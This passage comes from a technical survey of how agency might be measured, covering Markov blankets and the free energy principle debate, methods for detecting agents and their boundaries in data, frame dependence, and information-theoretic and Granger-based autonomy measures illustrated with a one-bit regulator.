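Those weights make the measure depend on an observer again. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if optimisation is measured by surprise, an agent scores lower the better we understand its workings, until an algorithm scores zero for the programmer who wrote it. The defence is that surprise is measured against what we would expect if no optimiser were present, whatever we actually believe.

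Another commenter thought that this didn't solve the main problem. Getting a taco takes less effort in Berkeley than in a desert, so the default distribution has to reflect how hard the task is in each place, and working out that distribution is then nearly all the work of measuring agency. A proposed substitute was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a state. It is meant to depend on the state and not on anyone's beliefs, but it is uncomputable, so it fails the requirement that a limited measurer can compute the score.

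Demski's alternative, in *Meaning and Agency*, drops the baseline and lets agency depend on the observer. An observer perceives agency in something when it does some task better than the observer could, so that the observer would endorse its choice over their own. The problem is that a chess master would then see no agency in a weaker player. Demski's answer is to consider smaller perspectives, with less time, memory or data, until the weaker player's moves look like an improvement.

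A flaw more serious for measurement is that a judge's endorsements may not rank such systems consistently from worst to best, so they can't provide a scale. For example, three advisers call a hidden coin toss. Y is wrong a quarter of the time, Z is wrong one time in a hundred, and X plays 1 exactly when Z is wrong. A judge who hears X and Y follows Y, because X alone carries no information about the coin. A judge who hears Y and Z follows Z. But a judge who hears Z and X doesn't always follow Z, because when X plays 1 the right call is the opposite of Z's.

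Demski leaves baseline measures a smaller role than intended. Once another method has drawn the boundary, they can be used to check after the fact whether anything inside it moves outcomes up an ordering.

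## Deciding where the system ends: locality and boundaries

For the one-bit regulator, we declared that the sensor and the action belong to the system. Most methods for drawing a boundary in an unlabelled record start from the fact that physical influence is local.

### Locality

A system affects distant things only through what lies next to it. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell might update from its own state and those of its neighbours. A square block 100 cells wide then contains 10,000 cells, but only the 396 along its edge have neighbours outside the block, so nothing outside can change the other 9,604 within a single step. Anyone who knows the interior's starting state and has a complete record of the edge can work out the interior's whole history without looking outside.

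The same idea has an information-theoretic form. Suppose some inner variables $M$ and outer variables $E$ depend on each other only through $B$, the variables between them. Then

$$I(M;E) \le \min\{I(M;B),\, I(B;E)\}.$$

By the data-processing inequality, relaying a message can lose information about its source but can't add any. The regulator's action depends on the disturbance only through the sensor, so it can't share more than 0.531 bits with the disturbance, however complex the wiring between sensor and action.

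Locality alone doesn't pick out any agents. A cubic metre of air also interacts with the rest of the world only through its surface, and so does every other volume one might draw. The search is therefore for an unusual surface, one that little information crosses compared with how much the variables inside it share. (Measures of individuality look instead for a set of variables that largely determines its own next state.)

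### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes two other sets independent once we know its values. Judea Pearl introduced it in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with networks of random variables. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus form the blanket of John's call. Once we know both, learning whether a burglar, a cat or a power surge set off the alarm doesn't help us predict whether John will call.

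In a causal network without loops, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes are included because independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect. For example, if the regulator acted at random, $D$ and $A$ would share no information by themselves, but they would share 1 bit once we knew $X$.

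To describe an agent, one divides the blanket into sensory variables $S$, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active variables $A$, through which the inside affects the surroundings. With $M$ for the internal variables and $E$ for everything else, the condition is

$$I(M;E \mid S,A) = 0.$$

Real boundaries leak information, so practical methods accept a boundary if $I(M;E \mid S,A) \le \varepsilon$, where the measurer chooses $\varepsilon$. Suppose the regulator stores its sensor reading in an internal register and acts on it one step later, but in one step out of a hundred the casing fails and the register picks up the disturbance directly. The register shares 0.0033 bits with the disturbance beyond what the sensor reading accounts for. This boundary would pass with a threshold of 0.01 bits but fail with one of 0.001 bits.

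A blanket can surround something other than the thing we care about. In the regulator, $A$ and $X$ together fix $D$, so $I(D;S \mid A,X) = 0$. The action and the result therefore form a perfect blanket between the disturbance and the sensor, even though the sensor reads the disturbance directly. The blanket condition doesn't distinguish the regulator from the noise it regulates.

### Reading agents off blankets

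Much of the interest in blankets comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. This framework starts by defining a "thing" as whatever has a Markov blanket (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, 2020). Friston and his co-authors then argue that once such a thing has settled into a steady state, its internal states can be read as inferring what lies outside. If that is right, one could find the agents in a world by finding its blankets.

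In an influential 2013 demonstration, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles moving through a viscous fluid under short-range forces. A randomly chosen third couldn't exert electrochemical force on the others. Friston recorded which particles affected which at the end of the run, took the eight most densely coupled as internal states, and used the resulting network to find their blanket. On a map of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

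Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this is expected when particles are densely packed and affect only those nearby. They also point out that the network left out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and that a different threshold for calling two particles connected would have produced a very different network. Their main objection is that a blanket is part of a model, just as a contour line is part of a map and not of the mountain. They call Pearl's statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of the first is no evidence for the second.

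The knee-jerk reflex shows how Friston's procedure can count outside causes as part of a person. A spinal neuron fires either because the brain sends a command or because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, the neuron is its effect, and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer is therefore in the blanket, and the procedure would classify it as one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the neuron as internal instead doesn't help, because the leg's movement is then an active state, and so is a bystander's kick that moves the leg. A finer network could include the tendon and the nerve signal through which the hammer acts, but this would only move the blanket, since there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse.

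*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that there is only one construct, which takes different forms in static inference and in systems that change randomly over time. That answers the charge of confusing two mathematical objects, but it doesn't explain which network to use for the patient and the hammer. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, take the middle position that a model's blanket can come closer to a real boundary if the model also represents what makes that boundary, such as the processes by which a cell builds its membrane. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a creature that intervenes needs some representation of its own boundary to tell which events it caused, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

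### Two conditions under one name

Some works define the Markov blanket by the dynamics, requiring that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly. Others define it by the steady state, requiring that the inside and the outside be independent at any one moment, given the boundary. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proved, with counterexamples from noisy linear systems, that neither condition implies the other.

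Two small examples illustrate the same point. In the first, the boundary $B$ is a fresh coin toss at every step, and both the inside $M$ and the outside $E$ copy its previous value. The inside and outside never interact, but they are always equal, and the present value of $B$ carries no information about them. So $I(M;E \mid B) = 1$ bit, and the steady state has no blanket. In the second, the outside is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the inside copies the outside's previous value directly. At any one moment the two are independent, so the steady state has a perfect blanket even though the outside completely determines what the inside does.

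Friston and colleagues accept that neither condition generally implies the other, but say that the principle applies only where both hold and that early formulations failed to make this explicit. This defence narrows the principle, and Biehl and colleagues argue that even both conditions together don't justify reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside. They also examine a version that further restricts the dynamics, so that the four sets of variables influence each other only in a chain. The sensory variables then don't directly affect the internal ones, nor the active variables the external ones, so it is doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

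Researchers also dispute how often blankets occur. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) agrees that causal coupling has no straightforward relation to blankets, but expects blankets in systems with very many variables, each coupled to few others. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) claims that the probability of a blanket in such a system tends to one as the system grows, so that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) adds that the blankets in this result are "soft", meaning not entirely sealed. The title of *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) states the opposing worry about driven systems, which include living things.

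This defence weakens the case for using Markov blankets to measure agency nearly as much as the criticism does. If essentially every large system has blankets, having one can't distinguish a bacterium from a candle flame or a puddle. A blanket can identify a candidate to measure, but deciding whether the candidate is an agent takes a further test.

### Searching unlabelled data

Gunnar Zarncke's unsupervised agent discovery is an attempt to find such candidates in practice. Its input is an unlabelled table of numbers over time. The obvious method would be to try every way of labelling each variable as internal, sensory, active or external, but 50 variables allow $4^{50}$ labellings, about $10^{30}$. The algorithm uses clustering to avoid trying most of them:

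1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Compute the mutual information between variables and group those that share the most, into a chosen number $N$ of clusters.
3. Treat each cluster as a candidate agent and test whether it has a blanket, up to a leak of $\varepsilon$.
4. If the test fails, reduce $N$, which merges some clusters, and return to step 2.
5. Once the clusters pass, classify the variables in each as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

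The blanket condition concerns the next time step. Given the cluster's present variables, its next internal state and the next state of the surroundings should be independent:

$$p(M_{t+1},E_{t+1} \mid M_t,S_t,A_t) = p(M_{t+1} \mid M_t,S_t,A_t)\; p(E_{t+1} \mid M_t,S_t,A_t).$$

This test correctly passes the world where the inside and outside both copy the boundary, but it also passes the world where the inside copies the outside directly, because the outside's next coin toss is unrelated to the one the inside has just copied. To detect the direct copying, one would have to check whether the present outside helps to predict the next inside, using a transfer entropy that also conditions on the boundary, $I(M_{t+1};E_t \mid M_t,S_t,A_t)$. It is 1 bit in that world.

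In the regulator example, $S$ and $A$ share 1 bit, and each shares 0.531 bits with $D$. Clustering with $N = 3$ therefore gives $\{S,A\}$, $\{D\}$ and $\{X\}$, where $\{S,A\}$ is the regulator. With $N = 2$, the disturbance $D$ would be in the same cluster as the regulator. The result $X$ shares no information with any other single variable, so pairwise clustering leaves it on its own, even though $D$ and $A$ together determine it completely.

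Zarncke tested the method on simulated state machines in a shared environment. It failed when agents interacted or used the same resources, because they quickly merged into one. This is correct by the definition, since such agents aren't independent given their boundaries, but it means that a strict blanket test can't distinguish two people in conversation from a single larger agent. A looser $\varepsilon$ would keep them apart but would also accept more meaningless boundaries.

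The method misclassified variables that changed rarely unless the recording was very long, so Zarncke redesigned the machines to avoid such variables. For example, a fire alarm that never rang during the recording would be indistinguishable from the wall. The method also counted identical agents as one. Several solar panels that were far apart but responded to the same sunlight in the same way formed a single cluster, which passed the blanket test because each panel's state can be read from any of the others. The method can also draw false boundaries when the data omit a common cause, and it assumes that the agents don't change during the recording, which excludes agents that learn. Zarncke doesn't claim that it can yet find agents in real-world data.

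### Agents that move and replace their matter

A fixed list of variables can't describe most agents for long. If the variables are the contents of small regions of space, a walking person occupies different variables from one second to the next. If they are particles, the person gains and loses some with every breath. The tracking problem is how to identify, at the next moment, the same agent that was found at this one.

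Biehl notes that many existing methods identify important structures separately at each moment and then have to match them up across time. This usually works for a single glider crossing a cellular automaton. But when two similar gliders collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine which of the two it is.

His answer is to identify whole patterns in space and time from the start. A spatiotemporal pattern specifies the values of some variables at some times, and it can include different variables at different times. Biehl requires that every part of the pattern make the rest of it more probable. Living things seem to meet this requirement, since half an organism is a much rarer sight than a whole one. To turn the requirement into a number, divide the pattern $x_O$ into blocks by some partition $\pi$, and compare the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the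 blocks were independent. This is the specific local integration:

$$\mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x_O) = \log_2 \frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}.$$

A pattern's complete local integration is the smallest value across all divisions of the pattern into two or more blocks, and the pattern counts as an entity if this value is positive. A pattern made of two unrelated things does not count, because dividing it between them gives zero.

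A ring of eight cells contains a single mark, which starts in any cell with equal probability and moves one cell clockwise at each step. The pattern "mark in cell 3, then in cell 4, then in cell 5" has a probability of 1/8, and so does each of its parts. Any division into two blocks gives $\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/8 \times 1/8} = 3$ bits, and the division into three gives 6, so the complete local integration is 3 bits. Over the same three steps, cell 3 alone is occupied, then empty, then empty. This pattern scores only 0.193 bits because the cell is usually empty anyway. The measure therefore scores the pattern that moves with the mark much higher, without anyone having to match cells across time steps by hand.

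However, a higher score doesn't mean the regulator succeeded. A step in which it succeeds, with all four variables equal to 0, scores 0.152 bits. The weakest division separates the result from the other three variables, because a result of 0 is common whatever their values. A step in which the regulator fails scores 1 bit, because each part of that pattern is strong evidence for the others.

In Biehl's scheme, an integrated entity is an agent only if it also acts, perceives and pursues goals. He gives soap bubbles as an example of entities that aren't agents. His thesis defines action and perception but leaves goals aside. He also argues that any definition of entities should allow them to have parts, to move from one variable to another, and to be absent from some possible histories of the same world. A fixed set of variables doesn't meet these conditions. His approach takes a lot of computation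 because the number of ways to partition the variables grows quickly. Four variables can be partitioned in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about $5 \times 10^{13}$, so large systems need drastic approximations.

Beck and Ramstead keep the blanket but let it move. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025), the labels "internal", "boundary" and "environment" are themselves hidden variables that change over time. They start from dynamics in which the inside $m$ and the environment $e$ affect each other only through the boundary $b$:

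$$\frac{de}{dt} = f_e(e,b)+\eta_e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = f_b(e,b,m)+\eta_b, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = f_m(b,m)+\eta_m,$$

where the $\eta$ terms are independent noise. They then condition on the boundary's whole path over time, written $b_\tau$, and not just on its present state:

$$p(e_\tau,m_\tau \mid b_\tau) = p(e_\tau \mid b_\tau)\,p(m_\tau \mid b_\tau).$$

This avoids half of the problem that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found. In the world where the inside and outside both copy the boundary's previous value, the boundary's history determines both, so they share no further information.

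Their algorithm fits a model with two kinds of hidden variable. One kind summarises the large-scale behaviour of each object, and the other assigns every observed element its current role. The algorithm alternates between estimating these variables and updating the laws that relate them. Its Bayesian method favours divisions that make the overall dynamics simple. In small numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system. The fuse is the best test of tracking because the flame occupies different parts of the fuse as it moves.

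Beck and Ramstead say that the presence of a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else". They classify objects by the statistics of their boundary paths, so two objects with different insides but the same boundary behaviour belong to the same type. This satisfies the requirement that only what crosses the boundary should matter, but it makes an object's type depend on its environment. If the disturbance were always 0 and the sensor perfect, the regulator would have the same boundary path as a broken device whose sensor and action are both stuck at 0.

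### Choosing the boundary by its score

One could instead score every possible boundary and keep the best. Fagan (2026) defines the boundary this way in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*. He models the agent and its environment as two systems that interact only through "ports", which together form a Markov blanket. He then defines two efficiencies: the goal-directed physical work the agent produces per unit of information it irreversibly processes, and the goal-directed work it supports per unit of information it preserves internally. The agent's boundary is the smallest one that maximises these efficiencies.

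The proposal would exclude parts that contribute nothing. A brick attached to the regulator's casing adds nothing to the work the regulator does, so the smallest optimal boundary leaves it out. But the efficiencies count only work towards a goal, and in Fagan's formalism the measurer has to supply a separate operator that extracts this part of the work. The measurer would therefore need to know the agent's goal before finding its boundary. The two efficiencies could also peak at different boundaries. The paper is speculative and applies the same framework to quantum measurement and gravity. Its definition of an agent's boundary would need a worked case on a known system before anyone could rely on it.

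### Optimisation at a distance

John Wentworth doubts that the exact position of the boundary should matter so much. Air molecules constantly strike a person's skin and hair, and if the boundary is drawn around the body, every collision counts as an observation or an action. People also shift their boundaries, as when a driver identifies with the car. And if the boundary is drawn around a rock, the rock counts as a perfect optimiser of its own "actions", because whatever it does can be treated as its goal.

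He proposes counting only optimisation of things far away. In a network of causes, two parts are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. Someone planning a party acts now to affect an event distant in time and probably in space, and the layers in between are the states of the world on each intervening day. A rock in the corner of a room has almost no distant effects, so its perfectly optimised actions are no longer a problem.

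Distance also reduces the number of interactions that matter. Each noisy layer loses some information, so the only information that survives many layers is what every layer conserves almost perfectly. Suppose the regulator's result passes through a chain of relays, each of which flips the bit one time in ten. The result is 0 in 90% of cases at the start of the chain but in only 54% after ten relays. If the relays corrected their errors, the figure would stay close to 90%. The random impacts of air molecules behave like the chain without error correction, and they affect distant things only through summaries such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth defines an agent's observations and actions as the information in these summaries. The same summary passes through many successive layers, so it hardly matters which layer we call the boundary.

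Wentworth himself raised the objection that a faraway goal can always be converted into a nearby one. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of final outcomes to the value of earlier choices, can turn any preference about the party into an equivalent preference about today's actions. He answers that the conversion doesn't work in reverse, since a preference about one's own actions needn't correspond to any preference about distant things. But he had not shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't. A reader added that telling a rock from a human was never the hard part. The test would miss an incompetent agent that has little reliable effect on anything far away.

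### Finding agents by intervening

All these methods work mainly from observed statistics. *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead proposes a formal test that intervenes on the system. The test relies on the idea that an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The experimenter therefore changes mechanisms, the rules by which variables depend on their causes, as well as the variables themselves. If changing the rule that links an action to its consequences also changes the rule that produces the action, the action belongs to an agent.

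Suppose we change the regulator's last rule from $X = D \oplus A$ to its opposite, so that a matching action causes failure. An agent that aims at $X = 0$ would switch to doing the opposite of its sensor reading. The regulator keeps copying its sensor and fails nine times in ten, so it doesn't pass the test. But suppose an engineer checks the device every evening and rewires it whenever it has mostly failed. If the experiment lasts a week and treats the engineer as part of how the device gets its rule, the rule for $A$ changes in response to the rule for $X$, and the test detects an agent. Whether that agent is the regulator, the engineer or both depends on which variables the experimenter included.

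Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their discoveries are relative to a frame, meaning a choice of variables, so someone still has to decide what to intervene on.

### Dependence on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this admission. They divide the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* into four, and argue that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

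The most familiar choice is where to draw the system's boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or as an object that the person feels. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The program behaves the same in either case, but quantities such as its optimal policy can change. Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the choice of causal variables.

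Goals are even harder to identify, because every system that produces outputs is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of appearing to be a rock. A reward that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Lastly, whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. The regulator adapts with every change in its sensor if changes in its action count, but it never adapts if only changes in its rule count, because the rule $A = S$ is fixed.

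Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame that fixes all four choices. They describe their argument as philosophical and offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar position by a different argument. An agent can compress a gas, but so can wind pushing air down a mountainside. According to the paper, the "agent" in an account of such an event is the system whose own physical causes the account leaves out, so agency depends partly on how we describe events.

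Agency can depend on where we draw the boundary and still be objective, although Kagan and colleagues object that it can't. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both. The regulator is similar. If we draw the boundary around the action alone, the system takes in 1 bit per step from the sensor. If we include the sensor, it takes in 0.531 bits per step from the disturbance, and if we also include the disturbance, it takes in nothing. These numbers don't contradict each other, because each measures the input to a different system.

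Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in all frames, but nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that one might prefer frames in which treating the system as an agent improves predictions or explanations. Their argument doesn't establish that all frames are equally good. For example, the goal of being a rock fits everything the rock does, but it predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict.

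We can still measure agency when the score depends on the frame (the boundary, time step and goal), but a score reported without its frame is meaningless. Someone who chooses the frame after seeing the data can also give almost anything a high score. Researchers can address both problems by fixing the frame in advance, publishing it with the score, and repeating the calculation in similar frames to see which comparisons still hold. For example, the original regulator scores higher than the rewired one wherever we draw the boundary, but lower if we change the goal to $X = 1$.

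## Measuring how far a system determines its own next state

Once the boundary and time step are fixed, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own present state, rather than its surroundings, determines its next state. For example, a leaf goes wherever the wind pushes it, but a bird's movement in the same wind also depends on its hunger and the direction it was already flying. Autonomy may be a component of agency because a system that only passes on outside influences can hardly be the source of its actions.

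### Freedom from the surroundings and self-determination

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed two measures, both of which take the boundary as given. Write $V_n$ for the system's state at step $n$ and $E_n$ for the state of its surroundings. The first measure is

$$A_m = H(V_{n+1} \mid E_n,\dots,E_{n-m}) - H(V_{n+1} \mid V_n,E_n,\dots,E_{n-m}).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains when the history of its surroundings is known, and it measures the system's freedom from outside determination. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known. The difference between the terms is the conditional mutual information $I(V_{n+1};V_n \mid E_n,\dots,E_{n-m})$, which is zero whenever knowing the system's present state doesn't improve a prediction based on the history of the surroundings.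 A system that tosses a coin at every step has a full bit of freedom but scores zero, because chance rather than the system determines its next state.

The second measure ignores the surroundings:

$$A^* = I(V_{n+1};V_n).$$

$A^*$ is zero when the present state carries no information about the next one. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend $A_m$ for a system that can't influence its surroundings, and $A^*$ for one that fully controls them. Suppose a woman sets a metronome and then walks to its beat. Given the metronome's history, her last step doesn't help predict her next one, so $A_m$ is zero even though she chose the beat.

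Whether memory of the surroundings counts as autonomy also depends on $m$, which sets how much of the surroundings' history we condition on. Suppose a coin is tossed repeatedly in a device's surroundings, and the device stores the last two outcomes. At each step it keeps one old outcome and takes in one new one. The device scores $A_0 = 1$ bit for the outcome it kept if we condition only on the newest toss, but zero if we condition on the last two.

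### Splitting the prediction

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use the same quantities to look for individuals, which they define as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They start with everything that the system and its surroundings together predict about the system's next state, and split it in two ways:

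$$I(V_{n+1};V_n,E_n) = \underbrace{I(V_{n+1};V_n)}_{A^*} + \underbrace{I(V_{n+1};E_n \mid V_n)}_{nC} = I(V_{n+1};E_n) + \underbrace{I(V_{n+1};V_n \mid E_n)}_{A_0}.$$

The first split assigns to the system every regularity the system could account for, and the second assigns to the surroundings every regularity they could account for. The term $nC$ is the transfer entropy from the surroundings to the system. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed, so its own state already predicts any influence from outside. The difference $A^* - A_0$ is called non-trivial informational closure (NTIC). It is large when the system carries information about its surroundings, so that they provide little new information.

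To apply this to the one-bit regulator, let $E_n$ be the disturbance and $V_{n+1}$ the sensor's reading of it, which is also the action. The table compares the regulator with a few other one-bit systems. The copier repeats its surroundings without error, and the clock switches between 0 and 1 by itself. The lamp changes state whenever somebody presses its button, which happens at random on half the steps.

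| System | $A^*$ | $A_0$ | $nC$ | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, random disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Regulator, alternating disturbance | 0.320 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.320 |
| Copier, alternating surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock, random surroundings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock, alternating surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The regulator has no memory, so it scores zero on both measures of autonomy, but it succeeds 90% of the time. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a research report on the same measure, notes how closely autonomy and memory are related. If the regulator repeated its last action half of the time and followed its sensor otherwise, its autonomy $A^*$ would rise to 0.189 bits, but its success rate would fall to 70%. This is because the disturbance is random, so the last reading doesn't help the regulator cancel the next disturbance.

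If the disturbance alternates between 0 and 1, however, the same regulator, with the same wiring, scores 0.320 bits on $A^*$. Its last reading now predicts its next one, because both follow a predictable disturbance. The copier is the extreme case, since its surroundings determine every state it enters, yet its own past predicts its future perfectly and it counts as informationally closed.

$A_0$ correctly gives the copier zero, but it also gives zero to a clock that happens to run in step with alternating surroundings. The copier and that clock produce identical records, so no measure computed from the records could tell them apart. An experimenter can distinguish them by flipping the state once. The clock will then stay out of step, whereas the copier will be back in step after one more reading. Bertschinger and colleagues define causal versions of their measures for cases where one knows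 how the system and its surroundings interact. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) writes out the causal version of $A^*$. One sets the earlier state by hand, using each value as often as it naturally occurs, and measures how much information it gives about the next state. The copier scores 0 and the clock scores 1 bit.

Interventions don't settle how far the lamp determines its own next state. Neither its present state nor the button alone provides any information about whether it will be on next, but together they determine it. $A^*$ is therefore zero for the lamp, while $A_0$ is one bit. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases nobody can attribute the outcome to the system or the surroundings alone.

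Krakauer and colleagues describe the ambiguity by dividing information about the system's next state into four parts: unique information found only in the system, unique information found only in its surroundings, shared information found in both, and complementary information available only from the two together. $A^*$ is the system's unique information plus the shared information, and $A_0$ is the system's unique information plus the complementary information. They treat a high $A^*$ as the mark of an organism, a high $A_0$ as the mark of a colony that sustains itself through constant exchange with its surroundings, and a high $nC$ as the mark of something driven by its surroundings, such as a vortex. Researchers disagree about how to calculate the shared information, but under any method the system's unique information can't exceed the smaller of $A^*$ and $A_0$. If unique information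 is the standard, which is stricter than using either measure, only the clock in random surroundings determines its own next state.

Their own worked example shows why the stricter standard is useful. The system and its surroundings are two units with values of $-1$ or $+1$, and the system's next value $v'$ has probability

$$p(v' \mid v,e) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v'(\alpha v+\beta e+\gamma ve)}}$$

if the unit has no built-in bias. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of its memory, $\beta$ the pull of the surroundings, and $\gamma$ their joint effect. When the surroundings have a memory of their own, strong coupling to them gives a high $A^*$ with a low $A_0$ and $nC$. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as a system that has adapted and internalised the flow of information from outside. But the same pattern appears when $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both zero and the unit has no memory at all. With $\beta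 = 2$ and random surroundings, $A^*$ is 0 and $nC$ is 0.870 bits. If the surroundings instead keep their value with the strength used in the paper, $A^*$ rises to 0.705 bits and $nC$ falls to 0.165, although the unit is still only copying. A high $A^*$ is consistent with adaptation, but it isn't evidence of it.

These measures don't locate the boundary either. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, suggests adding variables to a candidate system until further additions stop improving its prediction of its own future. Neither $A^*$ nor $A_0$ can fall as the system gets larger, and an irrelevant object can make them grow. For example, if the regulator has a stone bolted to it, with a mark that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and never changes, $A^*$ for the pair is 1 bit. The 2020 version notes that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size.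 *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species in simulated ecosystems. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. Raw mutual information can never meet the second condition, so the criterion needs a score that corrects for size.

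### Autonomy by regression

Estimating these quantities for continuous data, such as temperatures or population sizes, takes many observations. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, introduced a cheaper measure, G-autonomy, and developed it in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). It adapts a test devised by the economist Clive Granger, in which one series "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other. Seth applies the test to a system's influence on itself. One fits a linear regression that predicts the system's next value from its own past and the past of its surroundings, and then a second regression that leaves out the system's own past. If the prediction errors are $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_R$,

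$$G = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon_R)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

G-autonomy is zero when the system's own past doesn't improve the prediction, and 0.69 when it halves the unexplained variance. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the regression test and the information measure are equivalent when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. For such data, G-autonomy is twice the conditional mutual information in $A_m$, measured with natural logarithms and over the same histories. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) reformulated G-autonomy for systems described by several variables.

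G-autonomy and $A_0$ no longer agree when the dynamics are nonlinear. The lamp's next state is uncorrelated with its present state and with the button, so neither regression predicts anything, and G-autonomy is zero while $A_0$ is 1 bit. G-autonomy also has the same weakness as $A_0$ in predictable surroundings. For the clock that runs in step with its surroundings, both regressions fit perfectly and the formula gives 0/0.

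### A causal boundary that moves

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed as a theory of consciousness, provides a different way to measure self-determination. Its central quantity, $\Phi$, is how much a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states beyond what separate pieces would do. To compute it, one sets the parts to each of their possible states, records how each state constrains the one before and the one after, and then finds the division of the system in two that loses the least constraint. $\Phi$ is the amount lost. Albantakis notes that $\Phi$ is zero if influence runs only one way through the system. The regulator therefore also scores zero, since influence runs only from its sensor to its action.

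Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, use $\Phi$ to replace part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, in which an agent modulates its interaction with the environment by changing some parameter. To apply that definition, someone must first pick out the agent and the parameter. Aguilera and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system whose causal boundary expands to include parts of the environment at some moments and contracts to exclude them at others.

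The model has a sensor $S$, a motor $M$ and an environment $E$, each with a value of $-1$ or $+1$. $E$ influences $S$, $S$ influences $M$, and $M$ influences $E$, all with strength 1, and each unit also has a weak pull of 0.25 towards its own last value. An extra connection from $M$ back to $S$, with adjustable strength $J_{SM}$, lets $S$ and $M$ modulate the input from $E$. Each unit's next value is random. If the pulls on it add up to $h$ towards $+1$, it becomes $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2h})$.

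Only two groups of units have a positive $\Phi$, the pair $SM$ and the whole system $SME$. When $J_{SM}$ is small, the whole system is more integrated than the pair, so no separate agent stands out. When $J_{SM}$ is large, the pair is more integrated, but its sensor barely responds to the environment. At $J_{SM} = 3$, when the motor and the environment push the sensor toward opposite values, it follows the motor at least 97% of the time. Around $J_{SM} = 1.1$, the more integrated group changes from moment to moment. The motor and the environment then influence the sensor almost equally, and its own previous value determines which it is more likely to follow. When they conflict, the sensor follows the motor 67% of the time if its previous value agreed with the motor, but only 43% if it agreed with the environment.

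To measure this switching, Aguilera and colleagues take the difference $\Delta\Phi = \Phi_{SM} - \Phi_{SME}$ in each state the system visits, and define

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|,$$

where the angle brackets are averages over time. If the same group is always more integrated, the two terms are equal and $\mathcal{A}$ is zero. It is positive only if $\Delta\Phi$ changes sign, and in the model this happens in a narrow range around $J_{SM} = 1.1$.

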